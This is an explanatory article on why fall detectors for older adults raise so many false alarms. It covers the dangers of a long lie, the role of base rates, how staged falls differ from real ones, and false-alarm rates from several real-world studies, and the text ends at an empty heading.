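# False Alarms and Alarm Fatigue in Fall Detection for Older Adults

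## What does a fall detector do, and what is a false alarm?

A fall detector is an electronic device that raises an alarm when a person falls, without anyone having to press a button. It is intended mainly for older people at home, in care homes or in hospital. It can miss a fall, or it can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when nobody has fallen. According to *Challenges, issues and trends in fall detection systems* (Igual, Medrano and Plaza, 2013), a person whose fall is missed may stay on the floor for hours and lose confidence in the device, while too many false alarms may lead carers to regard the detector as useless and stop using it.

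### Falls and the long lie

More than 14 million people aged 65 and over in the United States, one in four, report a fall each year, according to 2020 survey answers in the CDC's *Older Adult Falls Data*. About 37% of those who fall report an injury that needed medical treatment or restricted their activity for at least a day. The age-adjusted death rate from falls rose from 64.7 per 100,000 older adults in 2018 to 78.4 in 2024.

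Even a fall that breaks no bones can be dangerous if the person cannot get up. A long lie is a long time spent on the floor after a fall because the person cannot get up or call for help. Studies disagree on how long counts as "long". Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach (2023) compared 22 studies in *Concept of the term long lie* and found that several set the limit at one hour, others at five, ten or fifteen minutes, and some at no particular time. The review *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* reports that injury is seldom the reason people cannot get up, and that one in eight older people who fall spend more than an hour on the floor.

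The harm comes largely from lying still, which can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia, and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage the kidneys. Morin, Somme and Corvol (2024), in *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults*, studied 343 patients with rhabdomyolysis at a hospital in Rennes. More than half had acute kidney failure. Among patients aged 70 and over, the main cause of rhabdomyolysis was prolonged immobility after a fall.

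Lying helpless for longer seems to do more damage. In two studies reviewed by Kubitza and colleagues, patients had lain helpless for an average of 18.8 hours (Hüser and colleagues) and 1.9 days (Gräff and colleagues). Nearly all had physical complications, and their hospital stays averaged 14 and 27 days respectively. In a study by Gurley and colleagues, where patients had lain helpless for about two hours on average, complications were less common and hospital stays averaged two days. The three groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

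Many older people have a button that summons help, but it often doesn't prevent a long lie, which is a long time spent on the floor after a fall. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) shows why. Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year, and collected details of every fall through calendars, phone calls and visits. Sixty-six people fell, 265 times in all, and they were alone in 82% of the falls. Of the 66, 53 (80%) could not get up without help after at least one fall, and 20 (30%) lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once.

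Nearly everyone who fell alone and could not get up had a call alarm of some kind, usually a pendant or a call bell, but in 113 of 141 such falls they did not use it. Thirty-eight of the 141 falls led to a long lie, meaning more than an hour on the floor, and in 37 of those 38 the alarm went unused. When somebody did activate an alarm, help usually came in time, and only one or perhaps two of those 28 falls ended in a long lie.

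The reasons varied. One person kept the pendant on the back of a chair. Another had taken it off for bed, fell while undressing and lay on the floor all night. Some were wearing the alarm but chose not to press it because they wanted to get up by themselves or feared being taken to hospital. One woman refused an alarm because, according to her daughter, she thought it would keep going off by mistake. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie. It raised the odds about eightfold, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 2 to 31).

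These were very old people, and long lies are less common at younger ages. Fleming and Brayne cite an earlier British survey in which 16% of people over 65 who fell at home lay there for more than an hour. Their findings still support automatic detection, which they suggest could particularly help people with cognitive impairment. An automatic pendant removes the need to press a button, but it can't help someone who isn't wearing it.

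### From a movement to a response

Any fall detector starts with a sensor that turns movement into a signal. In a worn detector (a pendant, belt sensor or watch), this is usually an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, often together with a gyroscope, which measures rotation. *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* (Hrubý, Hrubá and Černý, 2026) describes systems that take 50 such readings a second. Other detectors use sensors placed in the room, including cameras, depth and thermal sensors, microphones, laser scanners and radar, which detects changes in radio waves reflected off a moving body.

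A worn detector goes everywhere with its wearer, but it works only if the wearer charges it and puts it on. A room sensor doesn't require the person to do either, but it covers only the rooms where someone has installed one.

Software then reduces the signal to a few features, such as the force of an impact, the speed of the drop or the angle of the body. Or it passes the signal to a model, often a neural network, trained on recordings of falls and ordinary activity. The result is a score for how closely the movement resembles a fall, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Simpler detectors apply thresholds directly to measured values, without a model. For example, a camera system by Diraco and colleagues (2010), which Igual and colleagues describe, flags a possible fall when the centre of the person's silhouette drops below a set height above the floor. It confirms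 the fall if nothing changes for at least four seconds.

Sitting down, or going from standing to lying, can produce much the same signal as a fall. Lowering the detector's threshold therefore catches more real falls but also reports more harmless movements as falls, and raising it does the reverse. Each threshold gives the detector a particular sensitivity (the share of real falls it reports) and false-alarm rate, together called its operating point.

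After a detector registers a fall, several steps may follow before the alarm reaches someone, as in the procedure Apple describes for its watch. When the watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays a message. The wearer can then call the emergency services or dismiss the alert. If the wearer is moving, the watch does not call automatically. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown that grows louder so that someone nearby may hear it. Unless somebody cancels, the watch then calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message and transmits the location. After the call, it sends a message to the wearer's emergency contacts.

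Letting the wearer cancel an alarm before it goes any further is a confirmation step. It presumably stops many needless calls. But the device does not call for help automatically if it detects movement, so a person who has fallen and is crawling towards the telephone must request help manually.

Hospitals and care homes also use bed-exit alarms, which are easy to confuse with fall detectors. A bed-exit alarm signals that a person is getting up, to bring staff to the bedside before a fall, while a fall detector reports a fall that has already happened. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, list the usual types: pressure-sensitive pads on the bed, chair or floor, sensors attached to the patient, and infrared or video monitors. On all 18 Melbourne wards in their trial, the alarms used pressure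 sensors on the bed or chair and could sound aloud, page a nurse, or both.

If the pad goes off when a patient stands up safely, the bed-exit alarm has worked correctly, even though nobody has fallen and a nurse may have come for nothing. Figures for false bed-exit alarms and false fall alarms therefore count different errors.

### Counting the errors

A fall detector can produce four outcomes: a true alarm, a false alarm, a missed fall, or correct silence when nobody has fallen. The counts in this table are an invented example in which frail people wear a detector for 1,000 person-days and fall ten times. That is about the rate in an evaluation by Lipsitz and colleagues (2016), in which nursing-home residents fell 89 times in 9,300 days. Each person in the example also makes thirty fall-like movements a day, a figure that Bloch and colleagues (2011) assumed when they tested a detector on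 a geriatric ward.

| | Somebody fell | Nobody fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 8 true alarms | 32 false alarms |
| **No alarm** | 2 missed falls | 29,968 correct silences |

Four measures follow from these counts.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real falls that the detector reports: 8 of 10, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-fall events, or of stretches of time without a fall, that the detector correctly ignores: 29,968 of 30,000, or 99.9%.
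- *The share of alarms that are real* is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms: 8 of 40, or 20%. Papers call it precision or positive predictive value.
- *The false-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms per person over a stated time: 32 in 1,000 person-days, or about one per person per month.

All four describe the same detector. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, four in five of its alarms are false because people make far more harmless movements than falls.

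Specificity has a further weakness, described by Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a review of 22 tests on real falls. Falls are distinct events that can be counted, but each research team has to decide how to divide the rest of the day into "non-falls". If the tester in the example counted only the 320 most fall-like movements, the same 32 false alarms would give a specificity of 90%. Bourke and colleagues (2016) saw a similar effect when they scored their detectors on two versions of one dataset. Specificity was between 83% and 91% with a strict selection of movements, and 98% or more with a looser one.

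The false-alarm rate avoids that problem but depends on use, because a watch in a drawer raises no false alarms. If the people in the example wore the detector only half the time, one would expect 16 false alarms instead of 32, and dividing by calendar days would give half the rate for the same device. Broadley and colleagues found that few studies reported wear time clearly. Wear time has less effect on the share of alarms that are real, since true and false alarms should fall together. For this reason they recommend reporting that share alongside sensitivity, and combining the two in the F-measure (their harmonic mean, 0.32 in the example). They accept that users and clinicians may find the rate over time useful, but suggest that the share of alarms that are real could serve them better. However, only the rate shows how often a family can expect the phone to ring.

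How many falls are counted depends on how a fall is defined. Broadley and colleagues use the definition from FARSEEING, a European project that collects sensor recordings of real falls. In that definition, a fall is an event in which the person unexpectedly ends up on the ground, the floor or a lower level. PALTmed, a professional association for long-term care medicine, reports that since October 2025 US nursing homes have also counted near falls, in which the person regains balance or somebody else catches them. If a nurse catches a stumbling resident and the detector raises no alarm, it has missed a fall under the US definition but not under the European one.

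### True alarms that need no help

A fall alarm can be correct even when the person doesn't need help. If a woman trips on a rug, falls, and gets up at once unhurt, a detector that reports her fall has raised a true alarm. A neighbour who hurries over may still see little difference between that and a false alarm.

People who fall at home can often get up on their own. Fleming and Brayne recorded 120 falls among people over 90 living in the community, and after 68 of them the person needed no help to get up. A detector that caught every fall and raised no false alarms would still have sent help to all 68. In care homes and hospital, the person needed help after all 83 falls.

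A person who falls may need help but not an ambulance. *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently* cites a systematic review by Ebben and colleagues, which found that between 11% and 56% of older people who called an ambulance after a fall needed neither transfer to hospital nor referral. Ambulance services call this kind of callout a lift-assist. It prevents a long lie for a person who cannot get up, so it would be wrong to count it as a false alarm.

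The burden of a needless alarm depends on who receives it. The wearer is often the first, and has to notice the alert and cancel it in time, perhaps in company or in the middle of the night. Relatives may get a message with the location of a fall but no information about whether anyone is hurt. Many pendants connect to a call centre, where an operator has to find out by voice what happened. In a care home or hospital, staff must leave another resident to check, and may respond more slowly after many alarms that needed no action, which is known as alarm fatigue.

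Emergency lines also receive fall alarms, and they already handle many falls. About 10% of emergency ambulance calls concern people aged 65 and over who have fallen, according to the systematic review *Ambulance responses to older adults who have fallen*. A false alarm takes up a responder's time. Apple tells users whose device calls by mistake to stay on the line until someone answers and explain that they don't need help.

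## Why does an accurate detector still raise mostly false alarms?

Most alarms are false mainly because falls are rare. The frequency of falls in a group is called its base rate. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimates that capturing 100 real falls would require recording about 100,000 days of activity, or roughly 300 person-years, assuming that about 30% of people over 65 fall each year.

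A detector worn by someone who falls about once every thousand days has to process all the walking, sitting down and turning over in bed between falls. If it raises one false alarm a month, it will raise about 33 false alarms per fall.

### Calculating the share of alarms that are real

Let *r* be the number of falls a person has in a year, *S* the detector's sensitivity, and *f* the number of false alarms it raises for that person in a year. The detector reports *S × r* of the falls, so it raises *S × r + f* alarms in total, and

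share of alarms that are real = (*S × r*) / (*S × r + f*)

*r* and *f* can be measured over any period, not just a year, as long as it is the same for both. Half the alarms are real when *f* equals *S × r*, that is, when false alarms are as common as detected falls.

People in care homes fall more often than people of the same age at home. In Australian aged care, *Development and internal validation of a dynamic fall risk prediction and monitoring tool* counted 32,296 falls in 4,159,374 resident-days, or about 2.8 falls per resident a year. In *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection*, Gertner, Dvir and colleagues (2026) found about 1.25 in England, but they selected half of their 12,012 residents because those residents had fallen, so their figure does not describe an average home. Two falls per resident a year lies between the two estimates.

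A home with 50 residents who each fall twice a year has 100 falls a year. A detector with 80% sensitivity reports 80 of them and misses 20. The table shows what share of its alarms are real at four false-alarm rates.

| False alarms per resident | False alarms in the home | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.049 an hour, day and night | 59 a day | 0.4% |
| 1 a week | 7 a day | 3% |
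| 1 a month | 50 a month | 12% |
| 1.6 a year | 80 a year | 50% |

The rate in the first row, 0.049 false alarms an hour, comes from a trial of a worn detector in elderly-care units, which also found a sensitivity of 80%. That is about one false alarm per resident every 20 hours, or one roughly every 25 minutes among 50 residents. Staff would respond to about 270 false alarms for each real one. At one false alarm per resident a month, there would still be more than seven for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise no more than 1.6 false alarms per resident a year.

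The first row assumes that everyone wears the detector around the clock. Broadley and colleagues report that residents in the trial wore it for an average of 14.2 hours a day. If the 50 residents did the same, the home would have about 35 false alarms a day instead of 59. But the detector would also catch fewer falls, so the share of real alarms would stay at roughly 0.4%.

Better sensitivity only slightly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all 100 falls but still raised one false alarm per resident a month, that share would rise from 12% to 14%. Halving the false alarms while keeping sensitivity at 80% would raise it to 21%.

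The base rate makes a bigger difference. If 50 people over 65 living in their own homes each fell once every three years, the same detector, at one false alarm per person a month, would raise about 13 real alarms and 600 false ones a year, so only 2% would be real. The most frequent faller in the study by Gertner and colleagues fell 23 times in a year. For that resident, the detector would raise about 18 real alarms and 12 false ones, so 60% would be real. The detector could therefore be worth using for the few residents who fall often, even if it is a nuisance to most others.

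Recorded fall rates may also be too low. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a study of patients with parkinsonian syndromes, routine reporting by staff and patients captured only 28.4% of the falls that video confirmed. At that rate, the 100 recorded falls in the 50-resident home would represent about 350 actual falls, and with one false alarm per resident a month, about a third of the alarms would be real. This is probably an extreme case, but when researchers check alarms against staff reports, they count a correct alarm as false whenever nobody reported the fall.

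### Why specificity misleads

Suppose a detector checks once a minute, day and night, whether each of 50 residents has fallen. It makes 26.28 million checks a year, and 100 of them cover a minute with a fall. With a specificity of 99.9%, it wrongly reports a fall in one of every thousand minutes without one, which adds up to about 26,000 false alarms a year, or 72 a day. If it catches 80 of the 100 falls, it raises only 80 real alarms a year. For half the alarms to be real, the specificity would have to be 99.9997%.

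Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct in 99.9996% of those minutes.

In a similar example, Bagalà and colleagues divide 48 hours of recording into 2,880 one-minute windows. A detector that wrongly reports a fall in 100 of them has a specificity of about 96%, which they call acceptable for a test, but it raises about two false alarms an hour.

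Specificity depends on how much rest the recording contains. Bagalà and colleagues divided 168 hours of recordings from seven people into 10,050 one-minute windows. None of the 13 algorithms they tested raised a false alarm while the wearer was resting, so they kept only the 1,170 windows with substantial movement. One algorithm raised 39 false alarms in those windows, a specificity of 96.7%. If they had kept the rest periods, its specificity would have been 99.6%. Either way, it raised between five and six false alarms a day.

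A specificity can be converted into false alarms per hour only if one knows how many windows the detector judges in an hour:

false alarms per hour = (1 − specificity) × non-fall windows per hour

The software in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) ignored windows in which the acceleration never reached 1.4 g, where 1 g is the pull of gravity. That left 20,783 windows in 180 daytime hours, about 115 an hour. At that rate, a classifier with a specificity of 95.5% raised 5.23 false alarms an hour, and one with 99.5% raised 0.56.

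Those rates are averages over 15 people who moved very different amounts, producing between 3 and 8,503 windows each in 12 hours. If the specificity were 99.5% for everyone, the most active person would get about 43 false alarms in that time and the least active almost certainly none. An active buyer therefore cannot use a specificity measured in frail, mostly seated people to predict how many false alarms to expect.

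Machine-learning papers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises sensitivity and specificity over every possible threshold, with 1 being perfect. Palmerini and colleagues had a classifier with an AUC of 0.996, but at their chosen threshold it caught 88% of falls and raised more than one false alarm an hour, which they considered unusable in any real-world setting.

### Converting between rates

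A detector's daily false alarm rate is its hourly rate times the number of hours it is in use each day. Multiplying the daily rate by 7 gives the weekly rate, and multiplying it by 365 gives the yearly rate. Any of these rates times the number of people gives the rate for a whole home. At 0.049 false alarms an hour, a detector in use around the clock raises 1.2 a day, 8.2 a week and 429 a year for each person. One false alarm a month is about 0.03 a day, or 0.0014 an hour with the same use.

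A daily total has to use the same hours in which the researchers measured the hourly rate. Palmerini and colleagues recorded ordinary activity only in the daytime, for 12 hours per person, so their rate of 0.56 false alarms an hour gives 6.7 in a 12-hour day. Multiplying by 24 would give 13.4, which is probably too high because people move much less when they are asleep.

A false-alarm percentage can't be converted into alarms per day without knowing how many decisions the detector makes. *TaFall* (2026), which uses a ceiling or wall thermal sensor rather than a worn one, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% over 27 days in care facilities. That would mean about 22 wrong decisions per room per day if the detector made 20 decisions a second all day, the speed at which it can run, but only one in 55 days if it made one decision a minute. Several wrong decisions in a row may also produce only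 one alarm. *TaFall* also notes that a rate as small as 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day.

### What researchers report

Broadley and colleagues reviewed 22 real-world evaluations and found little agreement on which measures to report. Eighteen reported sensitivity, twelve reported false alarms per hour or day, nine reported specificity and eight reported the share of alarms that are real. None reported the F-measure, which combines that share with sensitivity.

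The teams also prepared their recordings differently. Six ran the detector over continuous data and compared its alarms with the times of known falls. Eleven cut the data into separate events, using windows of various lengths, including one second, 2.5 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and several then discarded the windows with little movement. Three used only the data close to each fall. In one of these, all the "non-falls" came from the two minutes around the fall, so the test included almost none of the ordinary day in which false alarms occur. Broadley and colleagues could not tell which method the remaining five studies used.

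Most of the studies were small, with a median of nine participants and 17.5 falls. Rounding can also obscure the number of false alarms. One study reported a specificity of 0.99 on 3,466 non-falls, which Broadley and colleagues calculate could mean anywhere from 18 to 51 false alarms.

The problem goes beyond these 22 papers. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors*, a review of fall detection in people with neurodegenerative diseases, found 53 studies that reported sensitivity and 53 that reported specificity, but only three that reported a false positive rate and one that reported predictive values.

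Broadley and colleagues object to counting non-falls, which rules out accuracy and AUC as well as specificity. They also want researchers to publish the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed falls. Palmerini and colleagues used the measures that Broadley and colleagues recommend but argue that every study should also report the false-alarm rate.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often falls happen, and falls are often far more common in research data than in life. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 20-minute recordings that each contained one real fall. Their best method caught 75% of the falls and raised 0.35 false alarms an hour, and 86.5% of its alarms were real. The formula gives the same share when *r* is three falls an hour, the rate in those recordings. For a care-home resident who falls twice a year, the same sensitivity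 and false-alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in 2,000 was real.

The study by Palmerini and colleagues has the same limitation. They report that 53.7% of their best method's alarms were real, but their data contained 143 falls and only 180 hours of ordinary activity. The share of real alarms in a study applies to a home only if people fall about equally often in both. A home's own share can be calculated from the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate and the home's fall rate.

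### Why staged falls hide the problem

A staged fall is one performed on purpose, usually by a young volunteer on a mat. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*, reviewed 243 studies, more than half of which relied mainly on staged falls in a laboratory. Only 21 tested a system on people aged 65 and over in real or partly real conditions. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, note that laboratory accuracies often exceed 95%, which can make the technology look ready for wide use.

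Falls make up a much larger share of laboratory data than of daily life. *MicroNAS* (Mohasel, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for people with a lower-limb amputation. Staged falls made up 1.7% of the study's data, and 60% of the data in an earlier study it cites. In the 50-resident home, falls occupy about 100 minutes out of 26 million.

Mohasel and colleagues' detector caught 97% of one participant's falls, and 87% of its fall reports for that participant were correct. They estimated that it would raise 936 false alarms a day for an active person who wore it for 16 hours a day and was in motion for two of those hours.

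Laboratory data also cover too little of ordinary life. Volunteers walk, sit, lie down and climb stairs when a researcher asks them to, and Bagalà and colleagues warn that such movements may differ from spontaneous ones. A script can include only the activities that somebody thought of. If a detector raises no alarm during any of the 20 movements in a script, its measured specificity is 100%, even if it would raise an alarm every time its wearer dropped into a low armchair.

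Staged falls also differ from real ones. Someone who stages a fall knows that it is coming and that the landing is safe, so they are likely to suppress the reflexes that would normally break the fall, as Broadley and colleagues point out. Mohasel and colleagues gave their volunteers glasses that blocked peripheral vision, but the volunteers still knew they were about to fall.

Real falls can be gentler and messier than simulated ones. Bagalà and colleagues collected 32 real falls, mostly from patients with a rare brain disease that impairs balance. Nine of the falls involved a wall, locker, bed, sofa or desk. Some people landed on their knees or buttocks and never lay flat, so an algorithm that requires a hard impact followed by a lying posture would miss these falls.

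Testing on staged falls can lead researchers to underestimate false alarms as well as missed falls. One algorithm tested by Bagalà and colleagues originally reported a fall when acceleration exceeded 3.52 g, and it had a specificity of 100% on laboratory data. To catch every real fall, they had to lower the threshold to 1.79 g, and the algorithm then wrongly reported a fall in about four out of five minutes of activity. Real falls were harder to distinguish from ordinary movement than the staged falls had suggested.

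The 13 algorithms averaged 99% specificity in their original tests on staged falls and 83% in the real-world test. This comparison is rough because the tests defined non-falls differently. Broadley and colleagues conclude that the difference in false-alarm rate between the laboratory and real life cannot be calculated from such data.

Camera systems have a similar difficulty. *OmniFall* (2025) trained a separate video model on each of several sets of staged falls, then tested each model on similar staged videos and on videos of falls outside the laboratory. One model's F-measure (out of 100) dropped from 100 on the staged videos to 58.8 on the others, and another's dropped from 72.9 to 16.9.

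*Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) offers a possible explanation, which it calls "Stunt Actor Bias". Young, healthy people who fall on purpose don't have the muscle weakness, loss of sensation or slowed reactions that lead to many falls in frail people, so a model trained on their falls may learn signs that are missing from real falls. This is still a hypothesis. The F-measure of the paper's model dropped from 89% on people it had seen in training to 36% on people it had not, but that test did not compare staged falls with real ones.

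## How often do worn detectors raise false alarms in daily life?

Among older people wearing fall detectors in daily life, researchers have reported false alarm rates from more than three an hour to one every twelve weeks. The detectors work in broadly the same way, and much of the difference comes from who wears the sensor and where, how the researchers tuned the software, and how they counted its errors.

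### What an accelerometer registers in a fall

An accelerometer lying still reads 1 g, and one in free fall reads close to zero. Most detection software combines the readings on the three axes into a single number, the sum vector:

sum vector = √(x² + y² + z²)

The total acceleration that a worn detector measures does not depend on the device's orientation. In a typical fall, it dips below 1 g as the body drops, jumps as the body lands, and settles near 1 g if the person lies still. The vertical axis shows whether the trunk has tipped over, because it reads 1 g when the wearer is upright and 0.5 g when the trunk leans 60 degrees from upright.

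The thresholds in this table are typical of the waist-worn algorithms that Bagalà and colleagues tested.

| Phase | Typical threshold | Ordinary movements that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Free-fall dip | Sum vector below about 0.6 g | Sitting down on a chair or bed |
| Impact peak | Sum vector above 2 to 3 g, within a second of the dip | Landing hard in a chair; on the wrist, washing one's hands |
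| Change of posture | Vertical reading of 0.5 g or less, two seconds after the impact | Lying down, bending over |
| Stillness | No usual value; the sum vector stays close to 1 g | Resting; leaving the device on a table |

Someone who drops heavily onto a bed and stays there goes through all four phases without falling.

The total acceleration measured by a worn sensor dips briefly during a fall, and also when a person sits down. Bagalà and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.73 g to detect this dip in all 29 of their real falls, and sitting on a chair or bed can take the reading below that. At this setting, an algorithm that relied on the dip alone raised between 27 and 84 false alarms a day.

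Fall impacts can also overlap with ordinary movement in sensor readings. The softest of the 143 real falls that Palmerini and colleagues studied peaked at 1.6 g at the lower back. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports wrist readings of about 15 to 20 m/s² (1.5 to 2 g) for both hand washing and a staged fall. A phone on the hip showed a clear spike in the fall and none during hand washing. Even so, a model that used both wrist and hip sensors raised many false alarms in people's homes until the team retrained it on those errors.

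To assess stillness, Palmerini and colleagues measured how much the sum vector varied over 24.5 seconds after the impact, and used a trained classifier to determine how much variation was too much. They chose that length because earlier work had found it best for distinguishing falls where people got up by themselves from those where they did not.

Detectors raise fewer false alarms when they require several phases of a fall together, but each added condition is one that a real fall may not meet. In the tests by Bagalà and colleagues, algorithms that checked only for an impact or only for a dip averaged more than 60 false alarms a day, and adding a check for a lying posture reduced the average to 20. One family of algorithms checked for both an impact and a lying posture, and some versions also checked for a dip and a minimum falling speed. These algorithms raised fewer than nine false alarms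 a day but caught fewer than 55% of the falls.

The algorithm that best balanced detecting falls against avoiding false alarms required acceleration to dip below 0.65 g and peak above 2.8 g, a downward speed of at least 0.7 metres a second, and a trunk tilt of more than 60 degrees for most of the next two seconds. It detected 83% of the falls and raised about five false alarms a day. Its developers had reported no missed falls and 0.6 false alarms a day in tests using staged falls by young volunteers and the ordinary activity of healthy older ones.

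### Six studies of daily life

Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published algorithms on stored recordings, mostly from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that impairs balance. On average, the algorithms detected 57% of the falls. In 24-hour recordings from three of the patients, the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day, depending on the algorithm and the patient. With only three patients, this range is more informative than an average.

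In a much longer recording, Kangas, Korpelainen and colleagues (2015) monitored 16 older people for 15,500 hours with a real-time detector (*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*). It caught 12 of 15 falls and raised 0.049 false alarms per hour of use, or about 760 false alarms for 12 real ones. After minor changes to the data analysis, the false alarm rate fell to 0.025 an hour.

In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on staged falls and everyday movements by ten young adults, then tested it on recordings of older people. Nine care-home residents in Canada wore sensors for 214 hours, and one of them fell. The classifier detected that fall and raised ten false alarms. In 172 hours of recordings from ten patients with progressive supranuclear palsy in Stuttgart, it detected seven of nine falls and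 raised 26 false alarms. False-alarm rates for individuals ranged from zero to 0.3 an hour.

Palmerini and colleagues had far more falls in their data. Their best classifier caught 81% of 143 falls and raised 0.56 false alarms an hour. They judged the sensitivity acceptable for real use, but not the false-alarm rate.

A small sensor attached to the trunk with a plaster is at the other extreme. *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* (Scheurer, Koch and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 20 people with an average age of 86, all but one of them in care institutions. The original software, developed on young people's staged falls, detected 3 of 11 falls and raised 0.43 false alarms per person per week. The team used those recordings to set new thresholds and added a temperature check that switched detection off when nobody was wearing the sensor. In a second,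 66-day phase, the new version detected 16 of 20 falls and raised 0.17 false alarms per person per week, or about one every six weeks.

Scheurer and colleagues considered that rate tolerable in a care home, where staff can check quickly, but too high for a private home, where a relative may have to travel. Of the second version's 28 alarms, 16 were real, but the participants fell about 1.25 times a month. For a resident who falls twice a year, about 15% of alarms would be real at the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

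In *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016) compared six months of records from pendants worn by 62 residents in Boston with the falls that nursing staff reported. The pendants detected 17 of the 89 reported falls. Of the 128 falls the pendants recorded, 111 matched no staff report, so the researchers counted them as false alarms.

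The next table reports the results of all six studies as false alarms per person per 100 hours of recording. A person who wears a detector 14 hours a day reaches 100 hours in about a week. The figure for Lipsitz and colleagues assumes that residents wore the pendant day and night for a total of 9,300 days.

| Study | Wearers | Falls caught | False alarms per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitz and colleagues | 62 nursing-home residents | 17 of 89 | 0.05 |
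| Scheurer and colleagues, after tuning | 18 people, nearly all in care homes | 16 of 20 | 0.1 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, before tuning | 11 people, nearly all in care homes | 3 of 11 | 0.3 |
| Kangas and colleagues, changed analysis | 16 older people | not stated | 2.5 |
| Aziz and colleagues, Canada | 9 care-home residents | 1 of 1 | 4.7 |
| Kangas and colleagues, real-time system | 16 older people | 12 of 15 | 4.9 |
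| Aziz and colleagues, Germany | 10 patients with a balance disorder | 7 of 9 | 15 |
| Bagalà and colleagues, best compromise | mostly patients with the same disorder | 24 of 29 | 21 |
| Palmerini and colleagues | people at moderate to high risk of falling | 116 of 143 | 56 |
| Bagalà and colleagues, all 13 algorithms | mostly patients with the same disorder | 57% on average | 13 to 354 |

A rate from a different group, people with multiple sclerosis, falls in the middle of this range. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a system by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues that combined a worn sensor with radio beacons around the home. It caught 92% of real falls and raised 0.65 false alarms a day, or 2.7 per 100 hours. The review converts this to two or three a week, but 0.65 a day is four or five a week.

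### Why the rates differ so much

The detector with the lowest false-alarm rate in the table also missed the most falls. A device that seldom raises an alarm will raise few false ones, so the false-alarm rate and the share of falls caught are each hard to interpret without the other. With a higher threshold, the classifier that Palmerini and colleagues trained would have raised about 6 false alarms per 100 hours instead of 56, while catching 54% of falls. The low rate of the tuned sensor that Scheurer and colleagues tested is harder to explain this way, since the sensor caught 80% of falls with a rate hundreds of times lower.

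Its wearers probably account for some of that. They were in their eighties, more than half had dementia, and most walked with a frame or rollator. The people Palmerini and colleagues recorded averaged about 68 and probably moved more, partly because the recordings of their ordinary activity covered only the daytime.

Rates also vary widely between people in the same group. One Canadian resident in the study by Aziz and colleagues wore the sensor for 84 hours without a false alarm, while another had four in under 15 hours. Five young adults had none in 28 hours, but even at the residents' rate they would probably have had only one or two. Results from a handful of people can therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

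Tuning makes a detector look better on the recordings its developers have already seen. Kangas and colleagues reported halving the false alarm rate by changing their analysis, but they did not test the change on new wearers. Scheurer and colleagues tested their tuned software on new recordings, but nine of the 18 participants had also been in the first phase, so the software had been tuned partly on data from the same people.

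A fall detection algorithm can perform much worse on another group's data. When Palmerini and colleagues ran the algorithm from Kangas's group on their own recordings, it caught 30% of falls instead of 80% and raised 0.82 false alarms an hour instead of 0.049, about 17 times the original rate. Their recordings cut off accelerations beyond 2 g on each axis, which may have hidden some impacts and caused the algorithm to miss some falls, but is very unlikely to have added false alarms.

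The effect of where a sensor is worn is hard to isolate because other factors usually change with it. Aziz and colleagues used a sensor on the breastbone in Canada, after several residents complained that the one at the waist was uncomfortable, and a sensor at the back of the waist in Germany. The false alarm rate was three times as high in Germany, but the wearers there also had a different illness and were about 20 years younger.

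False alarm rates also depend on how researchers count alarms. Palmerini and colleagues counted every wrongly classified window as a separate alarm, even when the windows were only seconds apart. A real device would probably send only one alarm in that case. Aziz and colleagues made their software pause for 30 seconds after each detection, which merges alarms that come close together.

Scheurer and colleagues relied on a log in which participants and care staff noted falls and false alarms, so their false alarm rate would omit any that nobody wrote down. Their sensitivity figure also leaves out falls that the sensor did not record. In the second phase, the log contained 23 falls, of which the sensor recorded 20. The system detected 16, or 70% of the falls in the log.

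The studies also differed in how they confirmed that a fall had happened. Aziz and colleagues had video of the fall in the Canadian home, while engineers in Germany looked for a matching signal at the time a patient or relative reported. Two experts identified each impact in the recordings of the falls that Palmerini and colleagues used. Palmerini and colleagues warn that unreported falls may remain in the data labeled as ordinary activity, where a correct alarm would count as false.

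### Falls that staff never saw

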